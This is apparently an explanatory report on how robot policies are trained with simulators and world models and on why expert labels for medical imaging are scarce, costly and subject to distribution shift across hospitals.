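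Developers who have a few real demonstrations can combine them with a much larger simulated set. This is called co-training. For imitation learning, the loss is a weighted average:

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

L_sim and L_real measure how badly the policy predicts the actions in the simulated and real demonstrations. In practice, α is the probability that the next training example comes from simulation. With α = 1, the policy trains only on simulated data. *HyperSim* (2026) describes co-training with α slightly below 1, which adds a small amount of real data.

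The weighting matters because the two sets differ in size. If developers pooled 72,000 simulated demonstrations with 50 real ones of similar length, fewer than one example in a thousand would be real. With α set to 0.9, one in ten examples is real, and the policy trains on each real demonstration 160 times as often as each simulated one.

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this on a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid at a table. Each robot had three tasks, with 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. The simulated data came from existing collections covering many other tasks and from new scenes that loosely resembled the real ones. Adding the simulated data to the real demonstrations improved performance on the real tasks by an average of 38%.

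The simulated scenes didn't have to match reality closely, which saves much of the work of tuning a simulator. But the policies still needed real demonstrations of each task. At the pace of *Zetta-RSR*, collecting 50 would take about five person-hours, which is manageable for one task but a lot for a robot that has to do thousands. Most of the tasks, such as moving a cup or closing a cabinet door, also required fairly little precision. The one pouring task used a ping-pong ball, so the simulator didn't have to model a liquid.

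### Where transfer works in 2026

Transfer from simulation is now routine for legged walking and agile flight. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute this largely to modern simulators' ability to run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Shi's lecture includes a policy that took 18 seconds to train on a 2020 laptop. It also shows a humanoid doing parkour and flipping off a wall without cameras, turning at up to 890° per second. These demonstrations have no published failure rates, and some humanoids still have trouble with staircases. Even so, developers can now expect a walking policy trained in a simulator to work on a real robot with little or no further training.

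It is also easier to write a good reward for walking. A simulator can reward a robot for moving at the requested speed without falling, but Shi notes that using a hand or moving objects while walking is much harder to reward well. One solution is to record a person doing the task, convert the movement to fit the robot's body, and reward the robot for following it. Domain randomization doesn't fix a bad reward, because a policy trained with one can still do the wrong thing even if it transfers perfectly.

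Transfer works only partly for grasping, assembly and tool use. Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly and rearranging objects on a table among the successes, but count contact, soft materials and realistic camera images among the main unsolved problems. Developers can avoid some of these problems by using depth measurements instead of colour images, which are harder to simulate.

The strongest results on contact-heavy tasks in 2026 are for tool use. They show progress, but the improved method in *DexSim2Real* still failed in about a third of real-world attempts, and Kedia and colleagues didn't test their hammer-swinging policy on a nail.

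Shi also shows a robot hand picking up a cup, turning a light bulb and unplugging a charger. The hand replayed movements that a program had worked out in simulation, with no corrections along the way, so the simulation must have modeled contact quite accurately for those movements. Replay only works if the objects start almost exactly where the program expects them, and the lecture gives no success rates.

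Transfer is least reliable when the simulator leaves out something important and nobody has real data to correct it. This often happens with cloth, liquids and human behaviour, but it can happen with simple objects too. OpenAI's robot hand managed only a few turns in a row with a ball, perhaps because the researchers hadn't varied how objects roll, or because a ball is more sensitive to small flaws such as screw holes. Randomization works best when developers know which properties to vary, and they usually need tests on real robots to find out. Aljalbout and colleagues consider it an open question whether the work of narrowing the gap will limit how much useful data simulation can provide.

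## Simulators built from real recordings

Randomization helps a policy tolerate a simulator's errors. Developers can also use real recordings, in two quite different ways, to build a simulator with fewer errors.

Researchers build simulators from real recordings in two ways. One is to rebuild a particular scene, such as a workbench with some gears on it, inside an ordinary physics engine, the program that calculates forces and motion. Researchers call this real-to-sim, or real-to-sim-to-real when they train a policy in the copy and then run it at the real workbench. The other is to train a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded video and robot actions to predict what happens next, without any laws of physics programmed into it.

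### Rebuilding a scene in a physics engine

In 2024 researchers at MIT introduced RialTo, which built a digital model of a robot's surroundings from a phone scan, as The Tech (2024) reported. A person still had to do part of the work by hand. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Worlds2Real*, gave the job to an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra. Their process goes roughly like this:

1. Someone photographs or films the scene and describes the task in words.
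2. The agent writes scripts that build a 3D model of each object, including any joints, and models the background separately. An object of known size can set the scale.
3. The agent estimates physical properties from the materials. For example, it can multiply an object's volume by an assumed density to get its mass.
4. If there is a recording of the object moving, the agent repeats the motion in the simulator with different values for friction and other settings, and looks for the values that match best.
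5. The agent checks that joints move and objects rest stably, and goes back to fix whatever fails.
6. A policy practises in the copy, and the researchers then run it on the real robot.

In seven tests on friction, bounciness and pendulum length, the agent's estimates from matching the motion had an error of 4.2%, compared with 25% for handbook values from a language model. If the friction estimate is 25% too low, the sliding block from earlier stops 12.5 cm short of its mark, compared with about 2 cm if the estimate is 4.2% too low.

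Some properties don't show up in a video. A full drinks can looks the same as an empty one, and how far a block slides doesn't depend on its weight, so the agent may still have to guess the weight.

The agent can also produce variations on the copy, with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. Gu and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 simulated demonstrations spread over 10 to 1,000 of these variations. The more variations they used, the better the policies did in unfamiliar simulated scenes. This is a cheap way to get the variety that a warehouse full of identical robot stations lacks.

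### Predicting the next image

A world model takes recent camera images and the robot's next actions, and predicts the images that will follow. Training adjusts it towards what the camera actually recorded, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. In simplified notation, with ô for a predicted image, π for the policy and M for the world model, practice works like this:

aₜ ∼ π(· | ôₜ),  ôₜ₊₁ ∼ M(· | ôₜ, aₜ)

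The policy chooses an action from the current image, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats.

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in a world model learned from the pooled recordings of Open X-Embodiment. The policy had already learned from real demonstrations, and to practise it needed only one image of a scene and an instruction, such as putting an eggplant in a basket. Each attempt ran for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged from the generated images whether the attempt had succeeded, and training compared the attempts in groups of eight.

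The world model never estimates shape, joints or friction as separate numbers, so developers can't simply correct a wrong friction coefficient. Scoring is also less certain than in a physics engine. The engine has the eggplant's exact position, but GPT-4o has to judge from generated images, and both the images and the judgement may be wrong.

### Results on real robots

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used a physics engine. Instead of copying real scenes, a language model designed 100 scenes from task descriptions, and other AI models generated the objects. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model. In all these studies, the policy started with imitation learning and then improved through RL. The table gives average success rates on real robots.

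| Study | Where the policy practised | Before | After | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Rebuilt scenes in a physics engine | 52.7% | 91.3% | Five precision tasks |
| Gu and colleagues | The real robot | 52.7% | 84.7% | The same five |
| Choi and colleagues | Generated scenes in a physics engine | 21.7% | 75% | Picking and placing |
| Sharma and colleagues | A physics-based simulator | 28.5% | 45% | Two with drawers, two with an eggplant |
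| Sharma and colleagues | A world model | 28.5% | 67.5% | The same four |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | With feedback from a world model | 43.4% | 75.1% | Four tabletop tasks |

The tasks and starting policies differ too much to compare results across studies, but comparisons within a study are informative. Gu and colleagues compared simulated practice with real practice, using equal amounts of data. The policy succeeded in 137 of 150 real trials after simulated practice and in 127 of 150 after real practice. Chance could explain the difference, but matching real practice is a good result for contact-heavy tasks such as inserting a peg or screwing on a bottle cap.

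The result depends on an accurate copy. When Gu and colleagues used two earlier reconstruction tools instead of their own, average success was only 60% and 65%. One, SimFoundry, rebuilt the gears without teeth and put the shafts the wrong distance apart. After practising on that copy, the policy fitted the real gear in 12 of 30 trials, compared with 13 before.

The hardest task was pulling a tissue out of a container and wiping a table with it. The policy succeeded 70% of the time after simulated practice and 60% after real practice, so the simulator's handling of soft materials can't be the only reason the task was hard.

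Nvidia employs some of the researchers on this study and makes the physics engine they used. The company says simulation now helps robots learn to align gears and connect cables (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*), but it also sells the hardware for this.

### Physics engines, world models or real practice

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects RL for robots to come through real-to-sim-to-real with traditional physics engines. Vedder compares robot models to language models, which first learned by imitating text. Imitation encouraged confident guessing, because a confident wrong answer often resembles the correct one more closely than an admission of ignorance does. RL on problems with checkable answers then made language models more reliable. Vedder thinks robot models are still at the imitation stage and have similar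 problems. People can correct a robot's mistakes and add the corrections to its training data, but Vedder doubts they can do this for every new task.

Vedder also writes that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on first-person video and teleoperation recordings. Huxiu had said the model had no robot-specific training. If Vedder is right, the model's sudden skill with robot arms is much easier to reconcile with the view that systems improve with relevant data.

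The comparison with language models is a good argument for some kind of RL, but it doesn't tell us where robots should practise. A language model can work on a real mathematics problem inside a computer, whereas a robot needs either a simulator or real objects. Choi and colleagues list practical advantages of simulation, including automatic resets and exact detection of success. A physics engine also keeps track of every object, so a cup can't vanish halfway through an attempt.

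Sharma and colleagues object that traditional simulators require someone to model each object and scene, and that they have trouble with soft materials and realistic textures. Their world model did better than the simulator on three of the four tasks, even though the simulator included copies of the test setups and the world model wasn't trained on the test tasks. However, the starting policy rarely completed most tasks in the simulator, so the researchers had to give partial credit there, while they used pass or fail in the world model. The simulator also dated from 2024. Nine months after Sharma and colleagues' paper, Gu and colleagues' agent could do much of the modelling that used to need a person. None of these studies compared a copy built by such an agent directly with a world model, so Vedder's prediction remains open.

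Training directly on real robots avoids the reality gap. In *DayDreamer*, published in 2023, a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in one hour of real practice, using a world model trained during that hour. The robotics company Physical Intelligence also favours RL from real experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, though the company has an interest in promoting its own method. Choi and colleagues object that real practice usually covers only a few scenes, which can make a broadly trained model overfit to those scenes. In their simulated tests, training on 50 scenes instead of one raised the success rate in unfamiliar scenes by 24.7 percentage points.

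Developers can also combine simulated and real practice. The robots in *TwinBridge* (2026) started in simulation and finished on real equipment, with a person stepping in when necessary. They averaged a 98% success rate on five laboratory tasks. *TwinRL* (2026) used a simulated copy to identify the starting positions that would be hardest for the real robot. The copy's success rates could differ from the real ones, but they ranked the positions in much the same order.

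### How well a world model predicts real scores

World models could also reduce the robot time needed for testing, as long as their scores match real ones. Some match much more closely than others. *ProWorld* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95 for its own model, and 0.33 and 0.67 for two others. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding information about the state of the scene to a model's training raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89.

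*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.983, from 540 evaluations of six policies. But its model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance. A policy normally chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so getting the whole sequence usually requires running the policy on a real robot first. The test is a good check of the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model could replace real trials.

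Even models whose scores correlate strongly with real results can overestimate how often a policy succeeds. Before *ProWorld*'s model was trained on examples of failure, the line fitted to its results implied a score of 18% for a policy that never succeeds in reality. Training on failures reduced this to 11%. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks look easier than they were.

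A model can also predict a robot's success rate correctly but get the reasons for its failures wrong, as *WorldFailBench* (2026) points out. If cups slip out of a real gripper but the model shows the gripper missing them, developers may work on the robot's aim instead of its grip.

### Where the real data goes

World models predict success too often, partly because they are trained mainly on demonstrations, which seldom include failures. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) replayed real robot actions inside a world model and examined 50 clips in which the robot interacted with an object. After training on demonstrations of the tasks, the model predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips where the real robot had failed. When the researchers added the policy's own real attempts, including its failures, to the training data, the model made this mistake in only one of the 20.

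Suppose a policy succeeds in 30% of real attempts. At the error rates from these clips, the first version of the model would show it succeeding 67% of the time, and more than half of those successes would be false. The second version would show it succeeding about 30% of the time, and 12% of those successes would be false.

Practice in the first version would mostly reinforce mistakes. If the model shows a cup rising whenever the gripper closes near it, the policy can succeed there without learning to grasp the cup properly. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit invented physics in this way. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that world models made the same kind of error, showing tasks completed after failed grasps, although it compared them with a conventional simulator instead of real robots.

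Errors also build up over time, because each predicted image becomes the input for the next prediction. If each second of prediction has a 2% chance of losing or misplacing something important, 67% of 20-second predictions will avoid such errors, but only 30% of one-minute predictions will. *ProWorld* compares several models after about 20 seconds and shows disappearing objects and misplaced grasps. Guo and colleagues' improved model stayed plausible for 20 seconds, which is enough time to scoop some peanuts into a bowl but far too little for a load of laundry.

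World models therefore still need real data, including real failures, but they can get more out of it. For each type of task, Guo and colleagues used 25 demonstrations and 100 real attempts, and their world model generated 1,000 more attempts. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, with 11.6 points coming from the generated attempts and the rest from the real ones.

The saving is larger when many tasks can share one model. Sharma and colleagues' policy improved on three of the four real tasks without new recordings of those tasks, because the world model had already learned from other laboratories' data. The approach stops working when a scene looks too different from those laboratories' recordings. *PlayWorld* (2026) addresses the shortage of recorded failures by letting a real robot play with objects on its own. The resulting model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88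 with real success rates.

Physics engines need fewer recordings because their developers have already supplied the laws of motion. Gu and colleagues still used 60 real demonstrations per task to train the starting policy, which would take about six person-hours at the pace of *Zetta-RSR*. The simulator replaced the real-world trial and error that followed.

When companies report how much real-world data they used, they sometimes count only the data that goes directly into the policy. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) claims that robots learned complex tasks with "zero real-world training data". But the company also says it records the robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task to build the simulation.

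New recordings also remain necessary as a policy improves, because it starts to reach situations that the old ones don't cover. Guo and colleagues therefore alternated between real attempts and practice in the world model, and *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) does the same. Each round by Guo and colleagues used 250 real attempts across five types of task, which would take about half a day on six robot stations at XDOF's pace.

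## Why expert labels are scarce in medicine

Developers can score a model that reads an X-ray only if somebody knows what was wrong with the patient, whereas they can score a robot within seconds of it dropping a cup. The label for a scan may be a yes or no for one disease, a grade of severity or an outline around a tumour. Developers can get it from a specialist who looks at the scan, from a doctor's existing report, or from what later happens to the patient.

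A specialist can label a case within minutes, but charges for the time and may be wrong. Taking the label from an existing report costs very little and is immediate, but the label will include any mistakes made in writing the report or extracting the label. Later events, such as a biopsy result or a death, are usually the best evidence, but they can take years and are missing for many patients. For example, if a radiologist judges a scan clear, the patient may never have the biopsy that would have revealed a missed cancer.

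*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on only 32 real cases, each with some misleading feature. It compared each answer with the patient's documented later clinical course and concluded that the systems stop reading an image at the first finding. Diagnosis codes in hospital records are a quicker substitute. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* used them to check whether US veterans received a related diagnosis within a week of a positive X-ray finding, but such a short window misses diseases that take longer to confirm.

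### The price of a specialist's time

Suppose three specialists each spend two minutes labeling every scan in a set of 100,000. That takes 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* puts radiologists' median pay at $420,860 in May 2025, or about $202 an hour. At that rate, the labels would cost $2 million, or $20 per scan. A survey of full-time doctors in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* puts radiologists' average pay at $571,000, which would raise the total to $2.7 million.

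Radiologists typically need less than two minutes to read a chest X-ray. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital, who averaged 14.8 seconds without AI help, excluding readings of more than 51 seconds. CT scans take much longer because they show the body in many thin slices. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, four radiologists averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes per lung-screening scan. In *Time Is Money*, Sexauer and Bestler (2022) calculated that dictating a report on a head CT takes 16 minutes on average.

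| Scan | Time per reading | Hours for 300,000 readings | Cost at $202 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 14.8 seconds | 1,230 | $250,000 |
| Assumed above | 2 minutes | 10,000 | $2 million |
| Lung-screening CT | 7.0–12.4 minutes | 35,000–62,000 | $7.1–12.5 million |
| Head CT | 16 minutes | 80,000 | $16.2 million |

These times come mostly from ordinary clinical work. Someone who only has to tick a box would be faster, but drawing outlines is slower. For *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a collection of liver scans, software first drew the blood vessels. A junior radiologist then spent 1.5 hours per case correcting the drawing, and a senior radiologist spent another half hour checking it. At that pace, 100,000 cases would take one person 100 years of full-time work.

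Suitable annotators are also hard to keep. *On the construction of a large-scale database* describes a project that recruited eight trainee specialists to mark blood-flow defects on lung scans. The project dropped five of them because their work was unsatisfactory or their schedules didn't allow them to continue.

Even so, a large company can afford most of these sums. Three readings of a scan cost $20 in the first example, at most a tenth of the usual price of a coding task. The United States had 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025, so 10,000 hours of work, split evenly, is about 21 minutes per radiologist. But each label covers only one question about one patient, and new scans become available only as patients come in.

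### Half a million grades for diabetic eye disease

Google bought labels on this scale a decade ago. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade 128,175 photographs of retinas for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Each photograph received between three and seven grades. The graders averaged 9,774 grades each, or about 528,000 in total over eight months, and one graded 62,508 images. If each grade took two minutes, the work would have cost about $2.5 million at today's median pay for US ophthalmologists.

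The resulting model detected disease serious enough to refer the patient to a specialist. It had AUCs of 0.991 and 0.990 on two separate test sets. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. At a setting suitable for screening, the model caught 97.5% of the referable cases in the larger test set and correctly cleared 93.4% of the other images.

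*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* later compared an algorithm of this kind with the usual human graders in Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm caught 97% of referable cases and the graders caught 74%, though the algorithm raised slightly more false alarms. Researchers have since taken on more detailed tasks, such as locating each lesion, which again require specialists' labels.

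The study by Gulshan and colleagues is good evidence that systems improve with labelled examples, but it also shows that the improvement can stop. When the team trained on smaller samples of its images, the gains levelled off at about 60,000 images, of which roughly 17,000 showed referable disease. The team thought that images from new clinics might still help.

### When specialists disagree

Eight ophthalmologists graded the larger of Google's test sets. They agreed unanimously on 85.6% of the eyes without referable disease but on only 19.6% of the eyes with it. The majority decision set the label, so most of the positive labels came from split votes.

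In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,958 images separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases graded moderate or worse by consensus. A majority vote identified 88.1%, and the specialists found the rest only through discussion.

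Some of the disagreements were oversights. Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and found that the most common cause of error was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Dust on the lens and similar artefacts also caused errors. Other disagreements had no obvious right answer, because the standard definitions didn't make clear whether an eye with many small bleeds was a moderate or a severe case. The specialists had to agree on more precise definitions before they could settle the grades.

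Errors like these limit how accurately a model's performance can be measured. Suppose 100 of 1,000 eyes are diseased, and the labels come from one specialist who catches 78 of the diseased eyes and wrongly marks 9 healthy ones as diseased. A model that copies all the specialist's mistakes will get a perfect score. A model that diagnoses every eye correctly will match only 78 of the 87 positive labels, so it will appear to catch about 90% of cases. It will also appear to raise 22 false alarms, all of them real cases that the specialist missed.

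Krause and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave their model sharper images. Its detection of mild or worse disease improved by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote, but its AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. A team with only the majority vote might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth using.

Random grading errors mostly average out in training. Gulshan and colleagues gained nothing from additional grades on each training image. But when they used one grade per image instead of an average of 4.5 in the set used to check the model's progress, measured performance fell by 36%. Krause and colleagues therefore trained on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and saved the expensive consensus process for 3,737 images used to choose the model's settings. Mistakes that most specialists share are harder to remove.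 Gulshan and colleagues warn that their model may perform less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would overlook.

Chest X-rays cause similar disagreements. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, published in 2026, readers agreed 87.9% of the time on whether an X-ray was normal. That sounds high, but if most X-rays in a set fall into one category, people will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

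κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 70% of the X-rays. Agreement on whether the lymph nodes were enlarged was only slight.

### Labels from existing reports

Radiologists have already described millions of scans while treating patients. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced a program that turns these descriptions into labels using hand-written rules. The program searches the summary of each report for a set of conditions and marks each condition as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the summary doesn't mention it. The CheXpert dataset contains 224,316 chest X-rays. Having specialists read each X-ray three times, at two minutes per reading, would have taken about 22,400 hours.

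Rules often misread ordinary medical language. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives "no evidence of pneumonia" and "cannot exclude effusion" as examples of troublesome phrases, and describes substantial rates of false positives and false negatives for some common conditions. *CheXbert* (2020) replaced the rules with a language model trained first on the CheXpert program's output and then on a smaller set of reports that radiologists had labelled.

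The two programs often label the same reports differently. In MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection, *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* found a disagreement rate of 39.1% for an enlarged heart and 10.1% for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung. When the programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate for an enlarged heart is at least half of 39.1%, or nearly 20%. The disagreement rates were lower on the veterans' X-rays, at 13.7% for an enlarged heart and 0.7% for atelectasis.

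Newer language models have made extracting labels from medical reports cheaper and more accurate. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling*, published in 2026, compared several methods on 2,923 reports about possible blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists took 32.8 hours to label them all, at a cost of €1,229.50, and got 95.0% of the entries right. A hybrid method that combined a language model with other techniques got 98.5% right for €0.40, while a language model alone got 85.1%. The reports followed a fixed template with 14 fields, which makes them easier to process than free text.

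*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, from October 2026, estimates that labelling 4,200 reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat cuts the human time by about 90%, to 6 to 12 hours of writing and testing instructions, and adds $76.40 in computing costs. When people labelled a sample of the reports independently, their agreement (kappa) was 0.957, far above the 0.59 for chest X-rays. The tasks differ, but people clearly agree more easily on what a report says than on what a scan shows.

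Extracting labels from radiology reports more accurately can't fix problems in the reports. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) addresses the discrepancy between labels taken from reports and labels that radiologists give when they look at the images. A radiologist may leave out a finding that doesn't affect the patient's treatment or that the treating doctor already knows about. A model trained on labels from reports therefore learns partly which findings radiologists write down, as well as what the scans show.

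### Getting more out of fewer labels

Hospitals also have many scans without usable labels, which developers can use for self-supervised pretraining. One method hides part of a scan and trains the network to fill it in, much as a language model predicts a hidden word. Another makes two altered copies of a scan and trains the network to recognise them as a pair. Developers then train the network on a smaller labelled set. Because the network has already learned what ribs and blood vessels usually look like, it should need fewer labelled examples to connect an unusual pattern with a diagnosis.

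Gulshan and colleagues used a related shortcut by starting with a network already trained to classify everyday objects in photographs, although those photographs did have labels. This earlier training improved the network's performance on retinal images.

Training a network to fill in hidden areas of an image may teach it little about very small signs of disease. Krause and colleagues note that a microaneurysm can occupy a single pixel of a 299-by-299-pixel image, or about 0.001% of it, so a network could reconstruct almost the whole image correctly without learning to notice the microaneurysm. Pretraining also reduces the need only for training labels. Developers still need reliable labels to test the finished model, and several specialists' opinions matter most for those labels.

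Active learning reduces the number of labels by choosing which scans to send to specialists. A common method is to choose the scans about which the current model is least certain. If the model gives a disease the probability *p*, its uncertainty in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A scan with a probability of 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while one with a probability of 99% has 0.08 bits, so the specialist sees only the first.

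The scans that confuse a model may also take people longer to read. In Shin and colleagues' study, radiologists working without AI help spent 18.4 seconds on X-rays that the software rated as abnormal and 13.1 seconds on the rest. Counting labels can therefore overstate how much time active learning saves. If it halved the number of labels but selected only the slower kind of scan, it would reduce the specialist's time by about 30% compared with labelling only the faster kind. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 study of diabetic eye disease, researchers rarely report how long each label takes, even though experts' time is the tightest constraint in practice.

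General models that accept both images and text can answer a question about a scan without labels for that task, but with lower accuracy. In *Adapt or Calibrate* (2026), several such models averaged 60.9% accuracy on one set of questions about medical images, 47.2% on a set covering more than forty clinical tasks, and 39.5% on questions about pathology slides. The study then examines what a hospital gains by labelling some of its own cases, either to improve the model or to learn when to trust its answers.

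### Rare diseases

All of these methods require enough cases of the disease. Google's model improved little after its training set reached about 17,000 images with referable disease. Models for other diseases may need more or fewer, but to find 17,000 cases of a disease that appears in one scan in 10,000, specialists would have to read about 170 million unselected scans. At $20 per scan, that would cost $3.4 billion.

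Searching old reports for the name of the disease would be far cheaper, but it can only find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. A disease that affects one person in a million has only about 8,000 patients worldwide. Even if every patient had a scan and every hospital shared it, the developer would have less than half the target, however much money was available for labelling.

Rarity also makes models hard to test. If a model catches 9 of the 10 cases in a test set, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 55% to over 99%. A disease doesn't have to be very rare to cause this problem. Gulshan and colleagues' larger test set had nearly 10,000 images, but only about 150 showed severe or worse retinopathy. At one of the model's settings, they could narrow its detection rate for those cases only to between 75% and 91%.

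General models might help with rare diseases because they can learn from textbook descriptions when hardly any scans exist, as medical students do for many of these diseases. But a written description may not be enough for a model to recognise a faint shadow on a scan, and developers still need real cases to test whether it can.

### General models compared with radiologists

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests general-purpose AI models on difficult cases. On the first version, released in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and the best model about 30%. By 20 November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51%, ahead of trainee radiologists' 45% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

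The 2026 version has 200 cases and also requires a confidence level. A confident correct answer earns full marks, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy.

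The scoring explains how both results can be true. Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 cases correctly with full confidence. If one is confidently wrong about the other 80 and the other answers "I don't know" to them, the first scores 400 points and the second scores 1,200. Several models would have scored much higher had they declined to answer more often. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, one of the leading entries, so the gap may already be smaller.

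*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorted AI systems by whether their answers depended on the X-ray, and found that some did not. Such a system can still score well if the diagnosis can be guessed from the question's wording or from which answer is most common. On a balanced set of X-rays, three radiologists were more accurate than every system tested.

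The rise from 30% to 51% in under three months does not fit easily with the idea that progress in radiology has to wait for specialists to label more scans. The rise would count against that idea if it came from better general reasoning, but would be consistent with it if Google had trained Gemini 3 Pro on a large new collection of labelled scans. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what medical data each model was trained on.

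## Why medical models fail at new hospitals

A model can do well on new patients at the hospital that supplied its training data and much worse at another hospital nearby. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model handles in use. Training on records from many hospitals would prepare a model for more of these differences, but few developers can get such records.

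### Why records stay in separate hospitals

Most hospitals keep their records in data silos, collections that outsiders can't easily use or combine, partly because of privacy law. The European Union gives health data special protection, and US hospitals generally have to remove names, dates and other identifying details before releasing records freely. The university hospital in Aachen, Germany, has 193,361 chest X-rays from its intensive care units. Outside researchers can use the full set only under a written agreement that forbids commercial use and redistribution (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026, *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*).

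Image collections also differ in format and labels. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues worked with seven collections from four countries. Some contained ordinary picture files, and others used DICOM, the standard hospital format, which can store an image with black and white reversed. Each collection had between 3 and 17 labels, and only two labels appeared in all seven. Radiologists in Aachen had graded the severity of each finding, but the team had to reduce the grades to yes or no to match the other collections.

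Hospitals also have little reason to give away scans they can license to companies, and companies that have paid for scans have little reason to share them with competitors.

As a result, many training sets are small and local. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), a review of published studies, found a median of 460 patients per study. It also found that 44% of the studies used data from one hospital and only 12% used data from more than one. Another 32% used a public dataset, but public datasets aren't necessarily varied. The four largest public collections that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used each came from a single hospital.

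### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* be a scan and *y* its diagnosis. A model learns from pairs drawn from the training hospital's distribution, P(x, y), which can change in several ways.

The same disease can look different on another machine or in another group of people, so P(x | y), the distribution of inputs x given diagnosis y, changes. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that looked for broken necks on CT scans. On a new group of older patients, it still caught about 85% of fractures, but the share of healthy necks it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

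Disease frequency, P(y), can differ between sites. Pneumonia is far more common in an intensive care unit than in an outpatient clinic, even if each case looks the same in both places.

A model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts disease only at the hospitals that supplied its training data. For example, radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, and hospitals use different tokens. If most of the training patients with pneumonia came from one hospital, its token predicts pneumonia in the training data even though it is unrelated to the condition of a patient's lungs.

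Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing a model at a new one wouldn't reveal them. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then score well on X-rays from almost anywhere but miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need the diagnosis.

### When the disease is rarer

Suppose a test catches 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the test catches 90 of them and raises 90 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients, so half of its alarms are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it catches 9 and raises 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are right.

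For a disease frequency *p*, the share of alarms that are right is:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

PPV stands for positive predictive value. The AUC is the same in both examples because it compares ill patients with healthy ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. A developer could truthfully report an equally good AUC at both hospitals while doctors at the second one learn to ignore the alarms.

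If developers know the new frequency, p, they can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. They multiply the odds of disease by the new p/(1 − p) and divide by the old one. For a patient with a 50% probability at the first hospital, the odds fall from 1 to 1/11, which is a probability of 8%. The correction makes the probabilities accurate but doesn't help the model tell ill patients from healthy ones. The hospital can reduce false alarms only by raising the alarm threshold, which means missing more cases.

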